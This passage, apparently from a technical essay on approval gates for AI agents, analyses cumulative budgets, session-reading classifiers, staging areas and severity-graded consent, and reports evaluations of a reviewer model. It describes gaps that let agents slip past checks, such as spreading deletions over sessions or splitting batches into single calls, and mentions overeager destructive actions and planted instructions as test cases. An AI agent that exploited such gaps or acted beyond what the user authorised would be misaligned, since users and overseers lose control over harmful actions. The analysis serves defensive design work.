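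| Asks once about the whole batch, before it starts | $6.00 |

The third row is a cumulative budget, like the one that Cheng and colleagues proposed for access to information. The gate adds up the possible losses and stops at the 67th deletion. By then $330 of damage may have happened, but the user can still prevent the other $670. Asking about the batch first is cheaper, but the gate would need advance notice of the batch, which the agent could provide by submitting its plan for approval.

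A budget needs a unit and a rule for when the total resets, and both are hard to choose. Dollars don't suit an agent that deletes records, sends emails and changes prices in the same session. If the total resets each session, an agent that spreads its deletions over ten sessions never reaches the limit. Attaching the budget to the database instead of the session would prevent that, and would also cover several agents working at once.

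Auto mode already counts refusals over each session, and Codex counts them over each turn, the work it does in response to one message. Codex interrupts the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the turn's last 50 reviews. Two hundred approved deletions wouldn't raise either count.

A classifier that reads the whole session is more likely than a fixed label to catch risk that comes from context. Auto mode's classifier receives the agent's earlier calls, so it could detect a long run of deletions. It also evaluates several commands joined into one call as a single action. But if Ji and colleagues are right that it treats batches as suspicious and single targets as routine, it is more likely to allow 200 separate deletions than the same deletions in one batch.

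Another option is to hold an agent's changes back until a person has reviewed them together. Wu and colleagues describe YoloFS, a file system that does this with a staging area. The 200 deletions would then appear as one list, making their number obvious. This works only for changes that can wait, which rules out most emails and payments.

### Severity as a standard for consent

Defenders of graded signals have a good answer to much of this. They can accept that consent is a separate question and use severity to decide how explicit that consent must be. A vague request may be enough for a harmless action, but the user has to name a dangerous action.

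When a second model reviews Codex's requests, the decision can depend on the user's authorization as well as the risk grade. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions need enough authorization from the user and must not match a rule that forbids them. The policy denies critical-risk actions. The reviewer can report its assessments of risk and authorization separately. Low and medium risk lead to the same response, so the four grades produce only three different responses.

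If the reviewer rated the force push high-risk, "clean up the PR" wouldn't authorise it, but "force-push this branch" would. The severity level still doesn't show what the user agreed to, but it determines how strictly the gate should interpret the user's words. Auto mode has a simpler, two-level version. According to Anthropic, an organisation can list parts of its infrastructure that the agent may change only if the user names the change.

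For the five test cases, such a standard might look like this:

| Action | Consent that would be enough |
|---|---|
| Overwriting a scratch file | A general request to tidy up |
| Paying $1,000, with an hour to recall it | A request to pay this supplier's invoice |
| Paying $1,000 with no recall | A request that names the amount and the account |
| Restarting the shared server | A request that names the server, and agreement from whoever runs it |
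| Emailing 3,000 customers' records | A request that names the file and the recipient, and agreement from whoever is responsible for the data |

The first three rows ask for increasingly exact wording, so ordered levels are useful there. In the last two, more exact wording from the user isn't enough, because other people bear the harm. This standard would stop the two payments only if the agent made the mistake. If the user typed the wrong account number, their consent would be explicit and the money would still go to the wrong place.

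Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex's reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from OpenAI's staff. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the grades contribute, because the researchers didn't test a version without risk levels. They also found that more capable models were better both at detecting risk and at working out what the user intended, so a better model might reduce both kinds of error without any change to the scale.

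Trębacz and colleagues also report misses that, unlike Anthropic's, came from disagreements about severity. In a wider set of tests with planted instructions, which added destructive deletions and data tampering, the reviewer stopped about 90% of the harmful actions. It allowed most of the others because it judged them not serious enough to stop, and the researchers often agreed. The gate's severity threshold does matter for these misses.
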